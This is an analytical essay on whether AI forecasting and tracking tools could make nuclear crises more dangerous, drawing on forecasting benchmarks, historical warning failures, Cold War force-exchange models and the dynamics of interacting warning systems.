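On ordinary questions about the near future, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that AI systems held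 five of the top ten places in that summer's main contest on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, but a year earlier he had thought they could not compete.

Metaculus also runs a direct match between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead shrank from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in the summer of 2026, which is not statistically significant. A team of all 274 AI entrants trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so agreement among many systems does not guarantee a good forecast.

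Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes how much the ForecastBench result means. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The institute acknowledges that the scores are old. Good Judgment also objects that many of the questions are unlike the novel geopolitical problems officials face. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. It adds that an older model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the market prices it had seen. If a newer system does the same, a leader who consults both the system and the market gets only one independent opinion.

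The Metaculus match answers the first objection, because its professionals competed in 2026. The objection to the questions is stronger for nuclear crises. The 2026 war in the Middle East provided a closer test. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested language models at 11 moments from the war's first days, giving them only the news published up to each moment and asking 42 questions whose answers could later be checked. The war began after the models' training ended, so they could not have memorised its outcome. The models were most reliable on economics and logistics and less consistent on political signals, unstable leadership and contests among many parties, which decide whether a nuclear threat is a bluff.

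The models' early answers also leaned towards quick containment, then shifted towards a longer war as news came in. AI forecasts therefore do not always exaggerate danger. Newer models may do better, but Li and colleagues studied only one war.

### Did software foresee the invasion of Ukraine?

The best-known claim for AI in strategic warning is that Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company, predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine "with 80% certainty four months in advance" for an American government client (Bajak, 2024, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*). That would put the forecast in late October 2021.

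If that is accurate, the company was well ahead of the public. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* puts the site's collective forecast of a Russian invasion during 2022 at 35 percent on 12 December, 52 percent on 18 January and 75 percent on 19 February, five days before the invasion. The company's lead over the intelligence agencies was smaller. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), a reprint of an investigation by *The Guardian*, reports that American and British intelligence gained detailed insight into the Kremlin's plans in the months before the war. By 10 December, the background note to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) cited an American intelligence report of a Russian plan involving 175,000 troops.

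The evidence for the company's claim is weak. Bajak does not reproduce the forecast or say what period the 80 percent covered. Anshu Roy, the chief executive, told Tollast that the software had detected unusual activity at strategic locations and then analyzed local purchases, which suggested that Russian forces were preparing for a long stay. His account explains how the software could have produced a warning, but it comes from the seller and was given after the war had started. Balakrishnan and colleagues call the prediction "reportedly accurate" but cite the same news story, so they add no independent support.

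Even a dated document would prove little, because it would show only one success. The invasion is evidence for a forecaster who gave it an 80 percent chance over one who gave it 35 percent, but only by a factor of about 2.3. Outsiders would also need to see the false alarms. Rhombus says it alerts customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. These are frequent enough to test the accuracy of its alerts, so a complete log of them would be much better evidence than the Ukraine story.

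A smaller episode in 2026 illustrates how a lucky forecast gets attention. On 25 February an Israeli newspaper published four chatbots' answers to the question of when the United States would strike Iran. *xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that Grok chose 28 February, the correct date, while ChatGPT chose 3 March, Gemini 4 to 6 March and Claude 7 or 8 March. Together they covered seven of the next 14 days. If the strike was equally likely on any of those 14 days, there was an even chance that at least one chatbot would be right. According to Dhanam Online's *AI for war forecast*, the newspaper had also repeatedly pressed each chatbot for a narrower answer. The resulting dates were more precise than the evidence could support.

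The public forecasts for Ukraine also show that a forecast can give a high probability of attack but little information about when it will come. The Metaculus question covered the whole of 2022. Its 75 percent forecast on 19 February is equivalent to a risk of about 0.4 percent a day, if the daily risk is assumed to be constant for the rest of the year. The belief that an attack was days away came from other evidence. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* records that President Biden had said he was "convinced" Putin had decided on war and that he expected an attack within days.

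People who have served in government disagree about how leaders would treat a machine's forecast. Stanley McChrystal, a retired American general who advises Rhombus, told Tollast that clear indicators put leaders in a harder position because "they can't dodge it". Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, told Bajak she doubted that any president would accept a warning whose only explanation was "the black box just told me so". If Weissgold is right, an opaque forecast will influence leaders most when analysts have first rewritten it as their own judgement.

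### Generated scenarios and "synthetic foresight"

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, argued in 2026 that generative AI blurs the line between forecasting and foresight, the planners' term for exploring scenarios. The AI can produce a detailed story of a coming war, with maps, troop movements and a percentage probability, and readers under stress may mistake it for a prediction. Johnson calls this "synthetic foresight". He warns that two sides' systems could react to each other, and he describes two ways synthetic foresight could mislead a single government.

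Forecasting software can make rare escalation seem normal. Human analysts have been reluctant to forecast catastrophes because such forecasts nearly always prove wrong and damage the analyst's reputation. Software lacks this restraint and can simulate hundreds of nuclear crises in an afternoon. Johnson expects that planners who see these crises repeatedly will write them into contingency plans, and that an outcome first seen in an exercise will eventually become the one they expect by default.

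Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, treat this as an established risk. They imagine planners whose software recommends a pre-emptive strike in six out of ten simulations and who then use that number in real assessments. The number would mostly reflect the choices and values that designers had built into the simulation, and every run would start with a crisis already under way. Even if 60 percent were the correct chance of a strike in such a crisis, and such a crisis had a 1 percent chance of arising in a given year, the chance of a strike that year would be 0.6 percent.

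Older psychological research suggests that a detailed scenario can make an attack seem more likely than it is. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in relations between Washington and Moscow was. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the break alone must be at least as likely because it could also happen without an invasion. The added detail made the scenario more believable, and generative AI can produce such detail with very little effort.

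In Johnson's other mechanism, ambiguous acts come to look like signs of hostile intent. In his fictional 2029 crisis, an Indian system estimates a 74 percent chance that Pakistan is preparing "nuclear signalling" within 72 hours and labels Pakistan's intent escalatory. The system has detected fuel convoys at night and closed roads near missile brigades. An analyst objects that the convoys match Pakistan's annual exercise and that nobody has seen warheads joined to missiles, but ministers raise the alert level anyway.

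The story contains two mistakes. Signalling is a threat or a demonstration, so a 74 percent chance of it is not a 74 percent chance of attack. The red banner reading "escalatory (high confidence)" also does not show how weak the evidence is. Suppose that such convoys appear before 90 percent of real attacks but also during 60 percent of exercise seasons. Seeing them should then raise the estimated chance of attack from 2 percent to only about 3 percent, which an analyst could explain to a minister.

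Johnson offers no observed case of either mechanism. He relies on existing research about intelligence failures and excessive trust in machines, and on fictional scenarios that he wrote with the help of ChatGPT and other language models. The ministers in these scenarios defer to the machine because Johnson wrote them that way. He warns that stories generated by language models tend towards escalation, so the tools may have contributed to the bleak endings. He also accepts that better institutions and design could make the same systems encourage restraint. His argument is a reasonable hypothesis about how people would behave, but it still needs to be tested with real officials.

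Leo Keay, a researcher on nuclear strategy, takes nearly the opposite view in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. Keay thinks that asking AI to predict a nuclear war is a mistake, and that AI is useful instead for mapping the many ways a crisis could go. He gives a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then runs a scenario hundreds of times under varied conditions. In these runs, nuclear use tends to occur when one side is about to lose a regional war, well before its survival is in question. It usually stays limited, and the most common endings are stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage. These results would show a leader who had seen only one frightening scenario that a crisis can stop at many points.

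Balakrishnan and colleagues see a similar benefit for intelligence analysts, who often struggle with evidence that contradicts their existing beliefs. A tool that lists other explanations could have helped the ministers in Johnson's story take the possibility of an exercise seriously.

Keay's results deserve some caution too. He reports that human exercises reached similar conclusions, but he had supplied the model with lessons from wargames, which partly explains the agreement. His runs also produce distributions of outcomes, which a hurried reader could mistake for probabilities. Keay and Johnson disagree mostly about how people will use the tool. An analyst with a week to compare 200 scenarios may well see more options, but a president with ten minutes will probably see only one scenario, chosen by someone else.

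### Warnings that leaders dismiss

Forecasts also fail when leaders pay them too little attention. American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages in December 1941, yet the attack on Pearl Harbor still surprised the United States. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the true signals were mixed in with many misleading or irrelevant ones, which she called noise, and that people noticed the signals that fitted what they already expected.

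On 27 November, the Navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" that listed the Philippines, the Thai coast and Borneo as likely targets, but not Hawaii. The Army's commander in Hawaii worried mainly about sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to hit from the air. On the morning of the attack, radar operators detected the incoming planes more than 130 miles away, but an officer who was expecting American bombers told them not to worry. The forecast of war was correct and well timed, but Pearl Harbor was unprepared because almost everyone expected the attack to come somewhere else.

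In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the political scientist Richard Betts found that victims of surprise attacks had usually received warnings but had doubted them or responded too late. Making a warning system more sensitive is an imperfect solution, because people stop responding after many false alarms.

Ukraine in 2022 fits this pattern. The CIA and Britain's MI6 correctly predicted Russia's invasion, but Taipei Times reports that other countries' intelligence services were unconvinced. Many European officials refused to believe that a full-scale war was possible in twenty-first-century Europe, according to NDTV, and President Zelenskyy was also sceptical. Critics compared the repeated public warnings to the boy who cried wolf. American leaders believed that the attack was imminent and already decided, but this belief gave them no reason to strike first, because Russia was preparing to invade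 Ukraine, not to attack the United States.

Some warnings look false because the response to them prevented an attack. In the spring of 1973, Israel partly mobilised its forces after signs that Egypt was preparing for war. No attack came, and the mobilisation looked like an expensive mistake. It remains unclear whether the mobilisation discouraged Egypt or Egypt would have waited anyway. Israel's intelligence chief, who had thought war unlikely, gained credibility, but he was wrong that October, when Egypt attacked.

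When a government acts on warnings, even an accurate record of warnings and outcomes can make correct forecasts look exaggerated. Suppose analysts issue ten warnings, each giving an 80 percent chance of attack if policy doesn't change. Each time, the government changes its policy, which cuts the chance to 20 percent. On average, two attacks will follow instead of eight. A critic who compares the warnings with the outcomes will conclude that the analysts exaggerate the danger fourfold, although every forecast was correct. A leader who believes the critic may ignore the eleventh warning and leave the chance of attack at 80 percent.

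## How force calculations and tracking tools create a sense of a closing window

Leaders can feel that time is short even when nobody forecasts an attack. Suppose a staff model projects that most of a country's missiles would survive a strike this year, but few would three years from now. The country's leaders may want to act before then, or at least buy new weapons quickly, even though the model doesn't account for the other side's intentions.

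### Counting what survives

A force-exchange model simulates one side's attack on the other's nuclear forces and counts the weapons left. For an attack on missile silos, analysts enter the number of silos and of warheads aimed at each one. They also enter the warheads' explosive power, reliability and accuracy, and the hardness of the silos, meaning the blast pressure they can withstand. Explosive power and hardness together determine the lethal radius, the distance within which an explosion disables a silo. If CEP is the circular error probable, the radius within which half the warheads land, a working warhead has this chance of landing close enough:

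1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

Multiplying the result by the warhead's reliability gives p, the chance that one shot succeeds. If the attacker fires two independent shots at each of N silos, the expected number of surviving silos is N × (1 − p)².

If an attacker fires two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and each warhead has a 60 percent chance of success, 160 silos survive (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the chance is 80 percent, only 40 survive, a quarter as many. No government can find out in advance which figure is right. It can test single missiles, but it can't rehearse sending 2,000 warheads at once, over a route it has never used, against silos another country built.

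Accuracy has a particularly strong effect because the formula squares it. Suppose a warhead disables any silo within 300 metres, and two perfectly reliable warheads are fired at each silo. About 412 of the 1,000 silos survive if half the warheads land within 375 metres of their targets, but only about 136 survive if half land within 250 metres.

The shots may not be independent either. If a shared guidance error made the second warhead miss every silo that the first had missed, an 80 percent success rate would leave 200 silos intact instead of 40. The first explosion might also destroy the second warhead as it arrived, which planners call fratricide.

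A single run of the model gives a count of surviving weapons but no date. The sense of a window comes from repeating the calculation for future years, using the number and accuracy of weapons that intelligence agencies expect the enemy to have by then. A dangerous period appears to start in the year when the count falls below some worrying level and to end in the year when the country's own new weapons arrive. Both dates depend on forecasts about weapons programmes.

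### The American "window of vulnerability"

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying land-based missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes the American alarm that followed. In 1976 Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator, compared the two sides' "residual potential", the total payload their remaining launchers could carry after an initial nuclear attack. By this measure the Soviet Union seemed ahead. Team B, an outside panel that reviewed the government's intelligence that year, argued that Moscow was seeking the ability to strike first, and so did the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group. By the late 1970s, participants in the debate often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of America's land-based missiles with as few as 210 of its own 1,400.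 At ten warheads per missile, those 210 would carry two warheads for each American silo.

The argument that this figure meant political danger had several more steps. American submarine missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, so a president who had lost the land-based missiles could retaliate mainly against cities. Because the Soviet Union would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities in return, the president would hold back, and Soviet leaders who expected this could bully the United States in a crisis. The window would open in the early 1980s, when more accurate Soviet missiles arrived, and close later in the decade, when new American missiles arrived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) reports that Henry Kissinger expected five to seven dangerous years.

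Intelligence projections made American missiles look increasingly vulnerable. According to Podvig, analysts estimated in 1978 that by 1988 no more than about 17 of 1,000 American silo missiles would survive an attack with two shots at each silo, while about 670 of 1,250 Soviet silos would survive an American attack. For only 17 missiles to survive, each Soviet shot would need an 87 percent chance of success. A 1981 estimate implied that 200 to 250 American missiles would survive an attack that year, but only about 100 would survive one by the mid-1980s.

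Critics objected that silos held only part of the American force. By the intelligence agencies' own figures, the rest could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy. The difference between 160 and 40 surviving silos was at most 360 warheads, while American submarines carried about 5,000. In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that fallout from an attack on the silos could kill between 2 million and 20 million Americans. A Soviet leader would have had to risk his country on the assumption that a president would not retaliate for those deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine also pointed out that the thesis was exclusively Western and that no Soviet authority supported it.

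### The Scowcroft Commission

In January 1983 President Reagan asked a panel led by Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, to review the future of the country's land-based missiles. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), usually called the Scowcroft Commission, accepted the calculation that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all 1,047 American silos with only part of its missile force. But it concluded that the silos' vulnerability, "viewed in isolation", did not justify urgent measures such as building new silos or defending the old ones against missiles.

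They reasoned that the bombers and the silo missiles protected each other. Soviet submarines could hit the bomber bases within minutes, but missiles from Soviet territory would take much longer to reach the silos. If the Soviets fired everything at once, more than a quarter of an hour would pass between the explosions at the bomber bases and the strikes on the silos. The president could launch the silo missiles in that interval, knowing that the attack was real. If the Soviets instead delayed the submarine missiles so that everything landed together, most of the bombers on alert would already have taken off. If they spared the bomber bases at first, the bombers would survive.

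The President's Commission on Strategic Forces recommended developing a small missile with a single warhead. An attacker who needs two warheads to destroy one gains little by striking first. But the commission also recommended putting 100 large MX missiles, each with ten warheads, into existing silos in the short term. Two Soviet warheads could in theory destroy ten American ones, so an attacker would gain much more by striking first. The commissioners argued that the United States needed the MX for bargaining with Moscow, and that 100 of them were too few to threaten every Soviet silo. The MX plan was also a political compromise after years of argument over where to put the missile. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records Reagan's endorsement on 19 April 1983.

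Soviet documents later undermined the calculation. Podvig checked the American figures against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party adviser on the defence industry. American intelligence had put the CEP of the improved Soviet missiles at 220 to 280 metres, but Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400. A similar gap tripled the number of surviving silos in the earlier example. Wartime accuracy might have been even worse, because Soviet test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres and missiles in a real attack would have flown 8,000 to 9,000.

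Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier, and he concludes that the window never existed. His broader claim that Soviet missiles could never have destroyed most of the American silo force is hard to reconcile with his result for 1991, but the case against a window in the early 1980s is strong. The Scowcroft Commission used the inflated figure but still reached a sensible conclusion about the supposed window, because it considered what the whole American force could do after an attack.

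### What Soviet modellers said

Vitalii Tsygichko, who built models for the Soviet General Staff, described taking part in tests between 1964 and 1966 that set off large charges near real missiles in silos, in interviews collected by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. A ground explosion less than a kilometre away was very likely to put a missile out of action, and a single explosion could typically disable two silos less than two kilometres apart. The General Staff responded by spacing its silos more widely and starting work on mobile missiles.

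Soviet planners assumed that American scientists had run similar tests. Satellite photographs showed American silos close together with little overhead protection, so the planners concluded that the United States did not expect to leave its missiles in their silos during an attack and must intend to fire them first. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* cites both Kataev and Tsygichko for this inference. This inference resembles Team B's reasoning a decade later, which also treated a technical feature of the weapons as evidence of a plan to strike first.

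The Soviet military adopted a policy of launching its missiles once American missiles were on their way. Its existing missiles took too long to launch for this, so it developed new ones that could leave within five minutes of an order. Tsygichko added that, as far as he knew, Soviet missiles were not aimed at American silos, because planners assumed the silos would already be empty. If he was right, the attack at the centre of the American debate was not in the Soviet war plan. Hines and colleagues caution that more senior planners might have targeted the silos without his knowledge. Some other interviewees believed Soviet commanders expected to strike pre-emptively once they saw American preparations to launch.

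Senior officers could also keep a model's results from spreading. In 1973 Tsygichko's institute found that a plan to hit every NATO airfield with nuclear weapons would contaminate the Warsaw Pact's own forces and territory. The chief of the General Staff, Viktor Kulikov, ordered Tsygichko to change the conclusions or retire. He refused and kept his job, but his superiors classified the findings so highly that they never reached the officers who planned exercises, and those officers continued to draw fallout as neat patches that troops could drive around.

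Another of Tsygichko's models gave a longer estimate of the time available. In 1984 the General Staff assumed that the United States could have 500,000 troops in the Persian Gulf and ready to fight within a month. The model's estimate was at least four and a half months. The United States took more than five months to assemble a force of about that size there in 1990 and 1991. Tsygichko gave this account in December 1991, however, so hindsight may have led him to remember the estimate as more accurate than it was.

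### When a location goes out of date

Unlike a silo, a mobile launcher can move, so its last known position is useful to an attacker only for a short time. A launcher that drives at 30 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 5 kilometres of that position after ten minutes, and anywhere within 15 kilometres after half an hour. Between those two times, the area an attacker must cover grows ninefold. Satellites, drones and intercepted radio signals can supply new positions, and software can combine this data faster than human analysts can, but the weapon still has to arrive before the launcher has moved too far.

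An attacker who has just located the launchers has a window of opportunity that closes when they move. The best time to strike may be early in a crisis, while most launchers are still in their garrisons. This gives the owner a reason to disperse them quickly or, if that seems impossible, to fire the missiles before losing them. Dispersal usually gives the owner more time, because scattered launchers are harder to destroy. But it can look to the attacker like preparation for an attack, and it removes the attacker's chance to strike the launchers together.

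An attacker needs to find nearly all of the launchers at the same moment. Suppose a tracking system has a 95 percent chance of locating each of 100 launchers, and its errors are independent. On average it would miss five, and the chance of locating all 100 would be only about 0.6 percent. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible, but that the attacker would have to simultaneously prevent a launch on warning, destroy the mobile launchers, and track every missile submarine in real time and sink them all within minutes.

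Governments have tried to solve parts of this problem for decades. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that American efforts to track Soviet submarines and mobile missiles succeeded far more than most analysts have recognised. But after the 1991 Gulf War, in which coalition aircraft controlled the sky over Iraq, an American survey found no conclusive proof that they had destroyed a single mobile Scud launcher. Sensors have improved enormously since then, but Russia's and China's launchers are much better protected than Iraq's were.

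### The RAND study of 2018

Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, asked whether AI could change this by 2040. They drew on three RAND workshops in 2017 and an earlier RAND model of strikes on mobile launchers. The model accounted for limits in sensing and image processing, and for the weapons' speed and effective radius.

Even if the attacker knew a launcher's exact position at the moment of firing, covering it with ballistic missiles that took ten minutes to arrive required three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by were enough. Conventional weapons fired from a few minutes away might also work, and a threat to use them is more credible. An attacker would therefore need weapons based very near the targets as well as better AI.

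Geist and Lohn concluded that even then, the window for an attack would last only minutes, which would pressure the attacker to act. The other side, seeing such weapons gather around its borders, might decide that it had to use its missiles or lose them. Better tracking tools could thus make both governments feel rushed.

Workshop participants disagreed about whether AI could track launchers. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought it could. Another group, which included an expert on software that generates fake examples to fool other software, thought states would always be able to hide launchers with such methods. For example, changes to an image that are too small for people to see can make a program misclassify it. Policy officials at the third workshop suggested attacking the sensors and communications links instead of the AI.

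### Can AI find them now?

Claims about AI and nuclear forces have since become bolder. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that AI could create a "transparent ocean" and might pinpoint every hardened mobile launcher. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives a more concrete account. On land, drone swarms could watch the launchers while software combined their data with other intelligence almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines on their way to patrol.

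Even accurate software can struggle to distinguish launchers from ordinary vehicles. Suppose it correctly identifies 95 percent of launchers and mistakes only one in 10,000 other trucks for a launcher. In a region with 100 launchers and a million other trucks, it will report 95 real launchers and about 100 false ones. Repeated observation would remove many of the mistakes, but the launchers' owner can add decoys. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect new technology both to improve surveillance and to give states new ways to deceive it.

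Submarines are harder to track because seawater blocks radio and light over long distances. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes that, for now, physics keeps the seas far from transparent despite advances in AI. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that the US Navy tested AI-powered sonar against submarines at a large Pacific exercise in 2026. Tracking an entire enemy fleet across open ocean is a much larger task. Underwater drones could carry more sensors, but they have trouble reporting what they detect. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Bruce Jones of Brookings on the "basic problems of physics" that limit communication with them. If a drone's report takes an hour to arrive, a submarine moving at only 5 knots could by then be anywhere in an area of about 270 square kilometres.

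The Scowcroft Commission predicted in 1983 that missile submarines would stay hard to find "for a long time", and it has been right about the quietest ones for 43 years. AI could still make them easier to find by designing better sensors and analysing their data, though no public evidence shows that it has done so.

Some countries' forces are much easier to find than others'. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes China's Type 094 missile submarines as far noisier than American and Russian ones, and judges that they would probably not survive a war. Only one of the six is on patrol at any time. North Korea has only a few ballistic missile submarines and little territory in which to hide its launchers, and DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* reports a secret American effort to use AI to track and target them. Geist and Lohn note that Russia and China fear that a tool built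 for use against a small nuclear power could develop into a threat to them.

### When belief is enough

In the earlier example, a first strike meant a loss of 80 and being struck first meant a loss of 100, so a leader needed to be 80 percent sure of an attack before striking. Suppose the leader comes to believe that the enemy's tracking software works, so that an enemy strike would also destroy the mobile launchers and raise the loss from being struck to 125. The threshold then falls to 64 percent, even if the software doesn't actually work.

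Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be destabilising merely because the other side thinks it works, and that one that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) repeats the first claim but cites their study for it, so it adds no separate evidence. The would-be attacker's beliefs also matter, because an attacker who doubts the software has good reason to hold back, even if the other side fears it. Such a mismatch is likely, since a government that knows its tracking is poor has little reason to admit it.

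Deception could calm these fears. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist later argued that AI may work better as a "fog of war machine" that hides forces than as a way to find them. But a government would feel safe enough to wait only if it trusted its own deception, and it can't easily check whether the enemy has seen through it.

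So far, fear that missiles would not survive an attack has led governments to change how they deploy and launch them, but there is no known case of it causing a nuclear first strike. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that AI could encourage riskier postures and shorten response times even if deterrence held. Geist and Lohn saw signs of this in Russia, which had once planned to scrap its large silo missiles and rely on mobile ones. Worry about American tracking seems to have contributed to Russia's decision to build the Sarmat, a large new silo missile. The Sarmat would probably not survive an attack without active defences, so Russia might have to launch it before the enemy's warheads arrived.

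## How two sides' warning systems can react to each other

When a government scatters its missile launchers because it fears an attack, the other side's satellites may detect the move. If that side's analysts or software treat scattered launchers as a sign of war, they will recommend precautions, which will look threatening in turn. Both governments can then grow more certain that an attack is coming, even though neither has planned one.

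### The loop step by step

Take two rivals, A and B, each with software that estimates the chance that the other will attack.

1. A's software reports a raised risk, perhaps because it has mistaken an exercise for something worse.
2. A's leaders doubt the report, but they send bombers to spare airfields and move missiles out of their garrisons, which costs little compared with losing them.
3. B's software has both movements on its list of indicators. Its estimate rises, and B's leaders take similar precautions.
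4. A's software detects B's precautions and raises its estimate again.

B's precautions look to A's leaders like independent confirmation of the original report, although B moved only because A did, so the attack now seems imminent. After a few more rounds it may also seem inevitable, because A's leaders see B's preparations continue and don't realise that their own are the cause.

The rising estimates are partly correct. A frightened government will launch on weaker evidence than a calm one, as Schelling argued, so B has become somewhat more dangerous. A's error is to treat B's movements as evidence of what B had intended all along.

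### How far the estimates rise

A small model shows how much depends on the strength of each reaction. Let each side start with an estimate of 10 percent and add k points for every point in the other side's estimate. If k is 0.5, both estimates rise from 10 to 15 percent in the first round, to 17.5 in the second and to 18.75 in the third. Each increase is half the one before, so the estimates settle at 20 percent. In general they settle at

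10 ÷ (1 − k).

The two sides' estimates settle at 50 percent when k is 0.8 and rise to 100 percent when k is 0.9, even though neither side has learned anything new about the other's plans. The right-hand columns of this table add an uncorrected false alarm that raises A's starting estimate from 10 to 15 percent.

| k | Both sides settle at | A, after the false alarm | B, after the false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
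| 0 | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 64% | 61% |
| 0.85 | 67% | 85% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the earlier example, a leader needed to be 80 percent sure of an attack before striking first. With k at 0.85, both governments' estimates settle below that level, but a single five-point error on one side pushes both above it.

The historian Benjamin Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces the mathematics of these reactions to Schelling's training as an economist in the 1940s, when he built models in which income and spending pushed each other up or down. Schelling's first surprise-attack game had no such multiplier, so he built a second model in which each side keeps adjusting its risk of attacking by mistake in response to the other's. He found that the two risks settle only if the product of the two sides' responses is less than 1. Each side in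 the model assumes that the other's risk will stay where it is, and is repeatedly wrong.

Schelling's condition means that the two sides' estimates can settle even when one government reacts strongly, as long as the other reacts weakly enough. If A reacts with a k of 1.2 and B with a k of 0.3, the product is 0.36, which is below 1, so the estimates settle at about 34 percent for A and 20 percent for B. If B doesn't react at all, the loop ends after one step.

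Faster rounds leave diplomats less time to intervene. With k at 0.9, the estimates take 15 rounds to pass 80 percent. At one round a day, that gives diplomats two weeks. If software and standing orders cut each round to an hour, both governments' estimates could pass 80 percent overnight.

### What makes the reactions stronger or weaker

Two warning systems react more strongly to each other when they track the same indicators. If both countries disperse their bombers as a standard precaution and both list dispersal as a warning sign, each will read the other's precaution as preparation for an attack. Automatic alerts also strengthen the reaction, because they remove the moment at which an officer might ask what the other side is reacting to. Hotlines weaken it by letting leaders ask each other directly.

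Knowledge of one's own side's moves also lowers k, but the people who run a warning system may not have it. An intelligence agency tracks foreign forces, while a separate command moves the country's own bombers, sometimes in secret. Unless someone enters those movements into the warning software, it can't distinguish an adversary's reaction to them from a move the adversary initiated.

In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* (1988), the Yale political scientist Paul Bracken argued that k is not fixed. He thought that American and Soviet forces had in some respects become one gigantic system, because each side's sensors detected the other's alerts almost at once. He called this "tight coupling". Layers of checks kept it safe in peacetime, and American commands handled some 1,500 false alarms between 1979 and 1982 without disaster. But going on alert removes some of those checks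 just as more reports reach headquarters. In the model's terms, a crisis could raise k from 0.5 to 0.9. Bracken compared alerts to ratchets, because in 1914 they moved countries easily towards war but were hard to reverse.

Bracken's clearest example of two forces reacting to each other ended peacefully. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast, where they could have hit bomber bases with very little warning. The United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and then dispersed the aircraft to show that it had noticed. The submarines soon returned to their usual stations. Bracken says only that the Soviets "apparently" detected the American moves, so the submarines may have left for other reasons. If they left because of the bombers, the reaction reduced the danger.

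Bracken also describes how unrelated reports can seem to confirm one another. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down over Syria, and a Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster, a White House aide, reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's plan for all-out nuclear strikes. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were a small escort for Syria's president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise.

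If each report had been three times as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night, the four together would have raised a 1 percent chance of attack to 45 percent. But that calculation assumes the reports were independent, and they may not have been on a night when staff at every listening post expected Soviet intervention. If they counted as a single piece of evidence, they would have raised the chance to only 3 percent. None of the four reports was of a Soviet reply to an American alert, so the episode shows only how a loop could start.

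More rivals make a loop easier to start. In the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, Bracken describes growing nuclear interactions among the United States, Russia, China, India and Japan. If each country reacts to every other with a k of 0.4, three countries settle at 50 percent, compared with about 17 percent for two.

### The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

The United States put its forces on alert almost routinely in the 1950s and early 1960s, according to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021). In 1959 it began ranking readiness by defence condition, or DEFCON, from 5 in peacetime to 1 for war. Smithsonian Magazine counts only four worldwide increases in readiness. That none of the four led to war is weak evidence of safety on its own, because even if each had carried a 30 percent chance of war, the chance of getting through all four would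 have been 24 percent.

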